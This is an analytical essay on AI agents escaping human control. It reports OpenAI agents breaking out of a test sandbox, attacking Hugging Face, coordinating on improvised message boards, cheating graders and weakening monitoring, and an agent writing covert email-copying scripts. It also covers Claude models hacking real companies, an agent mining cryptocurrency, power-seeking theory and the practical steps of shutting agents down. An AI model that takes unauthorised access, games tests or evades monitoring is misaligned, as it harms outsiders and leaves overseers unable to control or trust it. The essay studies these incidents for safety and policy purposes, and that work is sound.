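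The scale of the takeover is less certain. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that agents hacked "parts of the company's internal systems", some to cheat on tests and some to gain more freedom of movement. According to 80,000 Hours, the agents that gained administrator access to a computing cluster had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, so it is misleading to say in that case that the attackers came back. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, can't settle the scale because their work did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. Russell is right that the agents took over some of OpenAI's systems, but the evidence for how large a part they took comes mostly from the company itself.

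### The email scripts that never ran

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a case that separates the definitions in a different way. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) describes an agent, based on an internal research model, that was writing a document about health and fitness priorities during a training run on 17 October. When its record of the work grew too long for the model to process, the software replaced the record with a summary, a routine step known as compaction. The summary was accurate and still described the fitness document.

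The agent nevertheless began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it assumed that a colleague had reset its environment, and started building a replacement. It wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address, whose owner it called "attacker" in its reasoning. It looked up its original task and saw that the task had nothing to do with email, but dismissed the mismatch as a quirk of the test environment. It never delivered the document or ran the scripts, and no email went out.

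OpenAI's automated monitoring found the case, along with eight similar ones in the same training run. The company suspects that data meant to teach models to resist prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads) taught this model to produce such instructions itself. OpenAI removed one set of that data but says this set can't be the only cause, because models trained without it have behaved similarly.

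The email agent abandoned its assigned task completely but harmed nobody, whereas the July agents did real damage while still trying to pass the tests people had set them. Anyone who thinks the danger begins when an AI drops its assigned goal would have to rank the email case as more serious.

People hadn't lost control of the email agent under premise 5 or any of the stricter definitions. They had under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, if the bill doesn't require harm, because the agent went far beyond its intended scope. Stix and colleagues wouldn't class the incident even as a deviation, because it caused no harm. For Barrett and colleagues, the answer depends on the constraint. The agent broke a constraint that agents must keep to their tasks, but not one that no email may reach an unauthorised address.

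The European and UN definitions are the hardest to apply because they depend on whether people can *reliably* direct the system. Reliability is a rate, so a description of one agent can't establish it. Nine cases in a training run, for example, could be a tiny fraction of all attempts or a worrying share of them.

The outcome also doesn't prove that people had control. The monitoring found the scripts, and the agent didn't run them, but we would need to know whether anything would have stopped it if it had tried.

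### What no definition can settle

OpenAI prefers to call such cases "misalignment", according to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*. The word describes the model's behavior and leaves open whether people could have corrected it, so it suits the email case better than "loss of control" does. But an OpenAI spokesperson said in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* that the AI community has no clear standard yet for reporting misalignment.

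When lawmakers use a definition of loss of control to decide what companies must disclose, their choice of threshold can determine whether the same incident has to be reported. According to Booth, New York's RAISE Act has the same high threshold as SB 53. The act's sponsor, Alex Bores, said that the version the legislature originally passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident, but that the version the governor signed does not.

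Other questions need evidence, such as how often agents go beyond their limits and whether monitoring catches them before or after they do harm. Evidence is also needed to tell whether OpenAI could have ended the July runs if the agents had tried to prevent it, and whether the company found everything they left behind. People who agree to call the July runs a loss of control can still expect different answers to these questions.

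The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan blame the July events on neglected security methods. The UN panel agrees that OpenAI overlooked basic security, but it is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It doubts that safeguards designed today will still work against agents that can understand and plan around them. Developers could test this by giving more capable agents the same opportunities behind better safeguards and recording how many get past them.

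## Why taking unauthorised access is dangerous even in the service of a task

People can keep control of an agent, by most of the stricter definitions, and still have good reason to fear it. The counterargument to the sceptics makes this case:

1. Access that helps with one task helps with many others, so agents with very different goals have reason to take it.
2. How much harm an agent can do depends on the access it holds, whoever set its goal.
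3. Access can outlast the task that the agent took it for.
4. Each gain in access can make the agent harder to stop.
5. So an agent that takes access nobody gave it is dangerous, even if people set its goal and the goal is harmless.

The claim that unauthorised access causes harm is almost enough to show that taking it is dangerous, even in the service of a task. If such access is useful for many tasks, we should expect agents to take it often. If it lasts and makes them harder to stop, the danger can grow over time.

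When an agent takes access without authorisation, nobody has weighed the risk, and there may be no record of what the agent can access. Authorised access can also do harm, since a system administrator could severely damage most companies, but whoever grants it can weigh the risk first, keep a record of it, and revoke it.

### Why different goals call for the same things

In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to seek things such as resources and their own survival, almost regardless of what people had built them to do. In 2012, Nick Bostrom generalised this into a thesis now called instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom claimed that some instrumental goals are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.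 *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists his examples: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Later writers added keeping one's options open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a small example of a task leading a model to seek money. During a hacking test, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had to find a hidden string of characters, and decided that publishing a software package would help. To publish it, the model needed an account on a public website, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. Nobody had given the model any interest in money, but it tried several ways of getting some to pay for a phone number. They all failed, and it found a free email provider instead.

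Agents have also taken resources that their tasks didn't require. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba were training an agent when the company's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from their servers. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the traffic kept coinciding with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let somebody bypass the firewall, and had used the training chips to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been told to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks. The mining took computing power away from training, raised costs and exposed the company to legal trouble.

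*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of training. But mining is instrumental only if the agent meant to use the proceeds for something, and the description of the incident doesn't show that it did. The agent may have been repeating a pattern from its training text. The case is good evidence that agents take valuable resources without permission, but weaker evidence that they do so for the reason Bostrom gave.

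Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, which tests AI models, thought he saw the same tendency in the July incident. He said in Khaleej Times' *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026) that the model seemed to have escaped "before it even had a plan of what to do with internet access", which would be a case of keeping options open. But Ladish was speaking before the detailed reports came out, and at least some of OpenAI's agents had a narrower goal. The one that first tried to reach the internet in May did so to get particular files for its spreadsheet.

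### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Bostrom's argument is informal. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals.

In their model, an agent moves through a world with a finite number of states. In each state it chooses an action, which takes it to another state. Every state carries a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. A number γ between 0 and 1 determines how much it values later rewards. The power of a state *s*, as Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presents the definition, is:

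Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. E is an average over the possible ways of assigning rewards to states, weighted by how likely each is. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the fraction keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. So a state has high power if an agent could do well from there under many goals.

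Turner and colleagues then prove two theorems about options. The first is that an agent has at least as much power in state A as in state B, under most assignments of rewards, if every course open to it in B has a counterpart among those open to it in A. The second covers an agent choosing between two separate regions, one of which contains a counterpart for everything in the other. Entering the region with more options is at least as likely to be the best choice under most assignments. "Most" means that if we take any view about what the rewards might be and shuffle which state gets which reward, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the side with more options as favour the other.

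For example, suppose an agent can either stay in a sandbox, where it will end up in one particular state, or get network access and settle in one of three other states of its choice. We give the four final states rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and ignore anything the agent earns on the way. Of the 24 ways to assign these rewards, staying is best in the six where the sandbox state gets the 4. Getting access is best in the other 18, although nobody has given the agent a desire for access.

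Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to being switched off, which leaves an agent in a single state forever. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

The proofs assume an agent that always acts optimally. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that the theorems in this field assume the agent's goal is to maximise a running total of separate rewards, and that it faces particular kinds of situation. They also count possible goals without modelling how training gives an agent one goal rather than another. The sandbox example also assumes that the agent loses nothing by breaking out. An agent that expected to lose points for it would have to weigh that loss against the wider choice of actions it would gain.

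### The objections of Thorstad and Gallow

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks writers on AI risk treat three separate claims as one. The weakest is that things such as money and power would help agents achieve many goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents will pursue them. The strongest is that agents will pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Very few people want to rule the world, even though power would help with many goals. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

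Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems do not establish the strongest claim. "Power" in their sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power too. Thorstad also doubts the method of counting options. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with a huge closed network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where an agent can only do things like count sheep. By the same counting, most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland and stay there. Engineers could likewise make a sandbox more attractive than the internet by filling it with enough distinct but pointless states. If a clever agent would instead treat all these states as much the same, then its behaviour can't be predicted from the number of states, as the theorems require.

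Thorstad's other objection is that shuffling an agent's values only shows how different agents would behave. He values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. If we swapped those values, he would rob her, but it isn't mere luck that he has his actual values. Likewise, an agent that has learned good values from reasonable training isn't close to causing a disaster just because it would cause one if its values were shuffled.

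This is a strong objection to using the theorems to predict how real systems will behave. But training can push an agent towards gaining unauthorised access. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that seeking power often leads to results that developers reward, and that punishing the behaviour when they see it may teach a model to hide it. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of its agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. This is a better reason than the theorems to expect agents to take such access, because it concerns the goals that training actually produces.

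Thorstad is more optimistic about what language models learn. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently during a task. While preparing its package, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing it on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet it had reached was a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, and published the package.

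J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, asks what we could predict about an agent whose basic desires were random. *The Veto Variable* reports his answer that such desires bias the agent towards certain choices but don't guarantee them. He finds a bias towards keeping one's desires as they are, and another towards "choices which afford more choices later on". But he doesn't think this amounts to seeking power over people. As Thorstad summarises him, disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

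Christian Tarsney replied to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He models an agent that may rank final outcomes in any order and chooses the option with the best expected result. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in several precise senses, but that this often won't help us predict what an agent will do. For example, if an agent can take either a company's money or its data, we can't say which gives it more power unless we know what it wants. Predictions become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Tarsney defends only this step of the argument for catastrophe and isn't sure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

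Another criticism, from *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), is that these arguments assume a machine with one overriding goal. The paper says that evolved creatures juggle many goals and that a truly intelligent AI would have to be just as flexible. That flexibility may make an agent less ruthless, but people with many goals still find money useful. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions that having less power can also help an agent when others respond to what it is like. For instance, they may be more willing to work with an agent if they know it can't read their files.

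The critics weaken predictions of human extinction more than they weaken the counterargument. An agent can harm a company without wanting to rule the world, and Thorstad accepts that most of us pursue some money and power. A bias is enough to cause trouble when a developer runs many agents at once. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on one test, and when one found a way out, it could tell the others.

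### Harm without a hostile goal

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. It found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Each test had a fictional target, and the instructions said there was no internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look.

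In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second incident, Mythos 5's malicious package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into more of that company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application.

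None of these break-ins could have solved a test, because the hidden strings were in the fictional networks. Anthropic found no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and for most of each run the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. The Claude models therefore fit the sceptics' claim about assigned goals better than OpenAI's agents do. They still harmed outsiders, since stolen passwords do a company the same harm whether or not the intruder was following instructions. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its disclosure hadn't noticed the break-ins.

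An agent's goals affect what it does with its access. The Claude models were looking for a hidden string, and an agent with the goal of destroying data could have done much more damage with the same credentials. But nobody can yet reliably check an agent's goals, while defenders can check which systems it can reach. Michael Dalton, who works on security at OpenAI, told the Black Hat security conference in August that agents "ultimately are bounded by the privileges they can obtain", Cybersecurity Dive reports.

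The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem in its own hacking tests. According to 80,000 Hours, in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets on the internet that were not part of the task. 80,000 Hours mentions no resulting damage, but one agent targeted an open-source project with malicious code, which could have reached users who had never heard of the test if the project had accepted it.

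### Access that outlasts the task

The best evidence that access can outlast a task comes from OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI researchers said at Black Hat that agents had compromised the company's infrastructure weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026) isn't quite right that this went undetected for weeks. OpenAI's technical report says that around 26 May a team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff on call traced to the ExploitGym test and to agents using the package store as a message board, but they advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

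After agents gained administrator rights over the package store in late June, one created a lasting account there. On 9 July another agent tampered with the store's copy of some benchmark software to try to get its own target program to load the altered version. Other runs could have received that version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

Access that one agent takes without authorisation can be used by another. In the break-in of 19 July, agents used keys that earlier agents had left behind. These agents ran on a different model from the earlier ones, in the same family as GPT-6 Astra but with different later training. They gained control of a computing cluster and obtained access tokens for the services OpenAI uses to store secrets and manage identities. They also created public entry points that may have exposed part of the company's internal systems to the internet.

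None of this was necessary for the task OpenAI had set. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its models were trying to complete tests. If so, agents working on assigned tasks left behind a way for others to take over part of the company's infrastructure. The known harm was limited to the outage on 4 July and a clean-up in which OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and rebuild the cluster. The company says customer data and its products were unaffected, but 80,000 Hours points out that nobody independent has published an account of this part of the incident.

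Unauthorised access during training can also affect what a model learns. OpenAI says the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July ran on a model it had trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were still open. Wiping the earlier board could not undo what the model had learned in training, where using improvised channels had sometimes earned rewards.

### Whether access makes agents harder to stop

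Revoking the credentials people gave an agent isn't enough to cut off its access if it can make its own. An agent with administrator rights may also be able to interfere with the software that monitors it. According to the headline of a 21 October Reuters story cited in *I-HITL* (2026), OpenAI said its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system. Damage to monitoring can make agents harder to stop, even if they didn't intend that, because operators may take longer to notice what they are doing.

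But in July, the agents' added access also made them easier to notice, because they were making little effort to hide from people. The outage on 4 July led OpenAI to discover that they had taken over the package store, and the alarm on 19 July led it to discover the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that wanted to stay unnoticed could use the same access more quietly, so it would be unwise to rely on future agents being this easy to notice.

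### Warning shots or neglected security

80,000 Hours calls the July attack a "warning shot", meaning an early incident that does limited harm and gives people a chance to prevent something worse. Like Booth, it argues that the damage could have been far greater if the agents had chosen a more critical target. It also lists cases that came to light later, none of which did significant damage. In one, OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki in May and June, using it to share answers and ways out of their sandboxes.

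Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, bases her more alarming view on the speed of change. Six months before July, the publicly known cases mostly involved single agents that altered a test or read an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days to deceive a grader. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. In August, she expected them to be able to do this within about six months. Such an operation could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, until it controlled how the company built its AI systems.

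Cotra's comparison with earlier cases is informative, but her estimate that July was more than half of the way to a takeover isn't a measurement, because nobody knows how far there is to go. Her scenario also needs agents that want far more than a good score and keep wanting it across many runs, which is the gap Thorstad identified in the argument. The events of 19 July support one part of her scenario, since one group of agents had left behind access that another group, running on a different model, could use.

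Others saw an ordinary failure, which they said should surprise nobody because people at OpenAI had chosen to turn off some safeguards, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that people have carried out cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the skills that let models attack also let them defend. He added that OpenAI needs to raise money, and that investors take its stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful.

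Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and outside investigators later read the agents' messages. So OpenAI didn't invent the incident, although it does have an interest in how people see its models.

The argument about safeguards is partly right. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. Anthropic likewise says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. But although OpenAI had switched off protections against misuse, it still intended the sandbox to contain the model, and Anthropic's models still had their usual safety training. The Alibaba agent was not taking a hacking test, and the trouble at OpenAI began with a spreadsheet. Developers will keep running tests without the usual safeguards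 because they need to know what a model can do before they release it.

An incident can be a security failure and also involve dangerous agents. When nitroglycerine explodes in a badly run warehouse, the warehouse is at fault, but nitroglycerine is still dangerous because it needs careful handling. The harm in July required both a weak sandbox and agents that would exploit it. The same agents could not have reached Hugging Face from a properly sealed sandbox, and agents that kept to their instructions would not have gone there even if the sandbox had let them.

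Anthropic's three incidents illustrate this because all three began with the same mistake about internet access. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real company, but never stopped for that reason. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped on its own. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes how they began, but how they ended depended partly on the model. Anthropic warns that the models faced different situations, so this was not a controlled comparison between them.

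People who agree on all this can still disagree about what to do. Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, told the Associated Press that the lesson is "to not make them smarter". Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested to AFP the much simpler remedy of cutting the internet connection entirely. Which of them is right depends largely on whether defences can keep up with the agents. Dalton thinks basic security measures matter as much as ever, but calls the position "unsustainable" if better models help attackers more than defenders.

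The July record gives the pessimists some support, since agents got round OpenAI's repairs to the package store within two days. But the company had left the store connected to both the agents and the outside world, so the agents never had to get past the barrier Wang recommends.

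## What it takes to stop an agent in practice

Ending an agent's run takes very little time once somebody has decided to do it. Premise 2, that people could still shut the agent down, also depends on what happens before and after that moment. To stop an agent, people have to:

1. notice what it is doing
2. trace the behaviour to a particular system
3. decide to halt that system
4. reach every copy of it
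5. make sure the halt takes effect
6. remove what the agent has left behind

If any of these fails, the agent or its effects can continue. An operator can have a working switch throughout an incident and still not use it in time.

### July 2026 by the clock

OpenAI gave the times of most of the main events to the minute. The times of the mass ending on 12 July and the lockout on 13 July come from Wijk and colleagues and are less exact.

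| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since agents first read private files |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | An agent gets a Hugging Face server to give out private files | – |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Hugging Face's credentials appear on the agents' message board | 26 minutes |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own command on a Hugging Face server | 11½ hours |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many runs end together | 21 hours |
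| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents | Roughly 2 to 3 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alarm | 8 days 7 hours |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts ending the ExploitGym runs | 8 days 13 hours |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the research model | 18 days |

The mass ending on 12 July was probably not meant as a shutdown, though it looks like a successful one. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed the runs, because so many ended at once and the researchers saw no agents discussing their budgets running out at the same time. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, so the process was almost certainly not a response to the attack. The ending is good evidence that something outside the agents could end their runs, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have recognised the attack and ended the runs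 for that reason.

The delay of more than eight days before the alarm is the strongest evidence against premise 2 as a practical claim. By then, Hugging Face had itself ended the attack, so OpenAI's ability to end the runs had done nothing to limit the harm there.

Even after the alarm, OpenAI took five and a half hours to start ending runs. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI keeps passwords and keys, took full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring sensors. An agent trying to avoid a shutdown might have used those credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

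The runs seem to have stopped once responders started ending them. By 20 July, OpenAI had also blocked anyone from starting ExploitGym again. OpenAI could stop the runs, as sceptics say, but it did so too late to protect Hugging Face.

### Noticing, tracing and deciding

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, but it is unclear when. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put the detection on Saturday 11 July. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week". Both could be true if software flagged the intrusion on Saturday and staff responded on Monday. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a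 responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that some alerts used to take longer.

Working out what the agents had done was also unnecessarily hard. Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

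Even then, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack or who was running it, so it could not ask anyone to shut it down. OpenAI could end the runs but did not know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July, but OpenAI's own report gives 17 July.

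OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face three days later, partly by luck. The alarm on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, and nothing at first connected it to Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. If the agents had stored the credentials somewhere else, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover the link.

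People may notice an agent's behavior and trace its source, yet still not stop the agent. OpenAI's on-call staff traced the 27 June alert to ExploitGym and the message board two weeks before agents first read Hugging Face's files, but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The leaders responsible for the response in early July were still unaware of the board, so the on-call staff's findings apparently either did not reach them or did not seem important to them.

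Stopping the June run might not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI could have restarted its tests without fixing the weaknesses. Still, the decision to let the run continue shows how easily people can treat an alarm as a quirk of a test. Stopping a long run also loses work, and staff who stop runs after every false alarm will soon face pressure to stop fewer.

OpenAI has since changed its rules for when staff are unsure. Its monitors, which read models' reasoning and actions, should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the staff on call can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Under these rules, the staff in June would have had to rule out a problem before letting the run continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

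### Reaching every copy

The reset of the package store shows that a halt achieves little if the operator then restarts the same agents in much the same environment. OpenAI brought the rebuilt store online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, with the message board erased and the flaw that had given agents administrator rights blocked. Agents were back on the internet about 47 hours later, and about 63 hours after the rebuild an agent wrote the first message on a new board.

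Even these figures overstate how well the reset worked, because OpenAI didn't resume its hacking tests until 7 July. The earliest run that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 UTC that day. Counting from then, agents reached the internet in about three hours and started a new board in about 19 hours. The reset had removed the agents' messages, but agents still tended to leave messages and could still write to the store.

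The mass ending on 12 July was also incomplete. It stopped the attack's main coordinators, but agents that were still running collected more Hugging Face credentials that afternoon. Late that evening, they connected a machine they controlled to the company's private network. By 00:50 on 13 July, more than 23 hours after most of the other agents had stopped, they had downloaded source code through that connection. A few surviving agents could do this because the others had already found a way in and shared it on the board.

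OpenAI also had trouble finding every copy of the models. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On 29 July, it found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model from a particular point in training) that was still in light use. Nothing suggests that this checkpoint had hidden or caused harm. OpenAI had missed it during an emergency search for such models.

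OpenAI is now building a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task. Such a tool would have made the July response faster, but it can't halt copies of an agent running on machines that OpenAI doesn't control. There is no sign that the July agents copied their weights anywhere else. If they had, OpenAI would have needed help from the owners of those machines.

### What keeps running after the agent stops

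An agent can leave behind programs that keep running after it is stopped. On 11 July, an agent installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds, carried them out and uploaded the results. Ending that agent's run would not have stopped the script, and any other agent that could write to the dataset could have kept using it. To be sure of stopping the script, someone had to remove it from Hugging Face's servers, which OpenAI could not do by switching off its own agents.

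The access agents gain during a run can also last much longer than the run. On 9 July, agents obtained tokens for OpenAI's package store that were valid for a year. On 13 July, they stole the key the store used to sign its administrator passes. Other agents used the stolen key on 19 July to break further into OpenAI's systems.

The clean-up therefore took far more work than ending the runs. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines the agents had reached, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders closed 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, along with the administrator accounts the agents had made. One of those accounts had existed for about eight hours, including seven after responders started ending runs.

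### A stop message that did not stop anything

Copies and leftovers matter less when a person runs a single agent on a home computer, but the stop command may still not work. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, which runs an AI agent on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. She asked it to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to.

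According to her account, reproduced by Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted its record of the work into a summary and lost her instruction to wait. The agent started deleting email. She wrote "Do not do that" from her phone at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going, and she wrote that she had to run to the computer to stop it.

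The software had a stop command. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) quotes a user who told Yue that sending the single word "stop" would have ended whatever the agent was doing. She had sent only longer messages. PC Gamer found this odd and suggested that the story might not be real, but it also acknowledged that people panic. Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

OpenClaw version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after she posted, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). These match two of her messages word for word, which makes her account more plausible, although the release notes don't mention her.

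The notes also help explain what probably went wrong. The software compares each message with a list of stop phrases, and a match stops the agent without relying on the model. Any other message goes to the model as ordinary text, and the agent stops only if the model follows the instruction. Yue's instruction to stop was probably handled this way. "Stop don't do anything" isn't among the new phrases quoted in the notes, and the software still requires the whole message to match.

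We can't tell from the screenshot whether the model read Yue's messages and ignored them, or whether the messages were queued until it finished. Either way, the case is poor evidence that the agent was resisting shutdown, but it suggests that a stop command should work even when a frightened person words it badly. It also helped that Yue was watching and was close enough to run to the computer.

### What the law requires

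Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. Providers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". Requiring a safe state is sensible because stopping can itself do damage. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both the old and new copies unusable.

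The article also requires that overseers be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies. It sets no time limit for detecting a problem or halting the system, and it doesn't cover scripts or stolen credentials that an agent leaves on other people's machines. It probably wouldn't have applied to the July test, even in Europe, because the Act generally excludes research and testing done before a system goes on the market.

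In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly shut down both a model's training and every copy under their control. The bill covered internal models as well as products, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Even if it had become law, requiring developers to be able to shut a model down wouldn't have ensured that anyone noticed when to do it.

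Sanders and Casar's federal bill includes a ban on "subverting shutdown commands". The ban targets a model's ability to resist a command, which wasn't the problem during the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI gave one.

Companies may also be held legally responsible for a break-in by their agents. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against hacking, and how the case differs from the Morris worm. One difference is intent. An appeals court upheld Robert Tappan Morris's conviction under that law because he had meant his worm to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

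### How much a working switch is worth

People often discover a mistake in an agent's goal only when the agent acts on it. If they can stop the agent, the harm is limited to the damage it does before it actually stops, and they may be able to repair some of that. Being able to stop it is a large benefit because people don't have to get every instruction right the first time.

This worked in Yue's case, though not smoothly. The commands in her screenshot refer to moving old email to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. If the agent did nothing else, she could probably have recovered what it deleted. The lost instruction would then have led to some wasted time and embarrassment.

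The July timeline gives a rougher estimate of what a faster stop would have prevented. OpenAI's new rules allow about an hour for sending an alert and checking it. If OpenAI had halted every agent an hour after one of them first read Hugging Face's files, Hugging Face's credentials would already have been on the message board for 34 minutes. But the halt would have come more than ten hours before any agent ran a command on Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face could have replaced the credentials.

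OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and an alert helps only if staff act on it. Still, an earlier warning would plausibly have helped more than a faster off switch, since the agents had spent days discussing how to cheat.

Some of the damage would have been permanent however quickly anyone responded. Hugging Face can replace a password, but it can't make private data secret again once somebody has copied it. Other harm could happen before anyone reads the alert. An agent controlling a power station's equipment might damage it in seconds, so requiring staff to respond within an hour wouldn't protect it. For actions like that, the operator has to withhold access or have a person approve each action beforehand.

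## Why an agent with a goal might resist being stopped

Nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to stop while they were attacking Hugging Face, so the attack doesn't show how they would have responded to such an order. Theorists have studied the question for more than a decade, using imaginary agents simple enough that an agent's best choice can be calculated.

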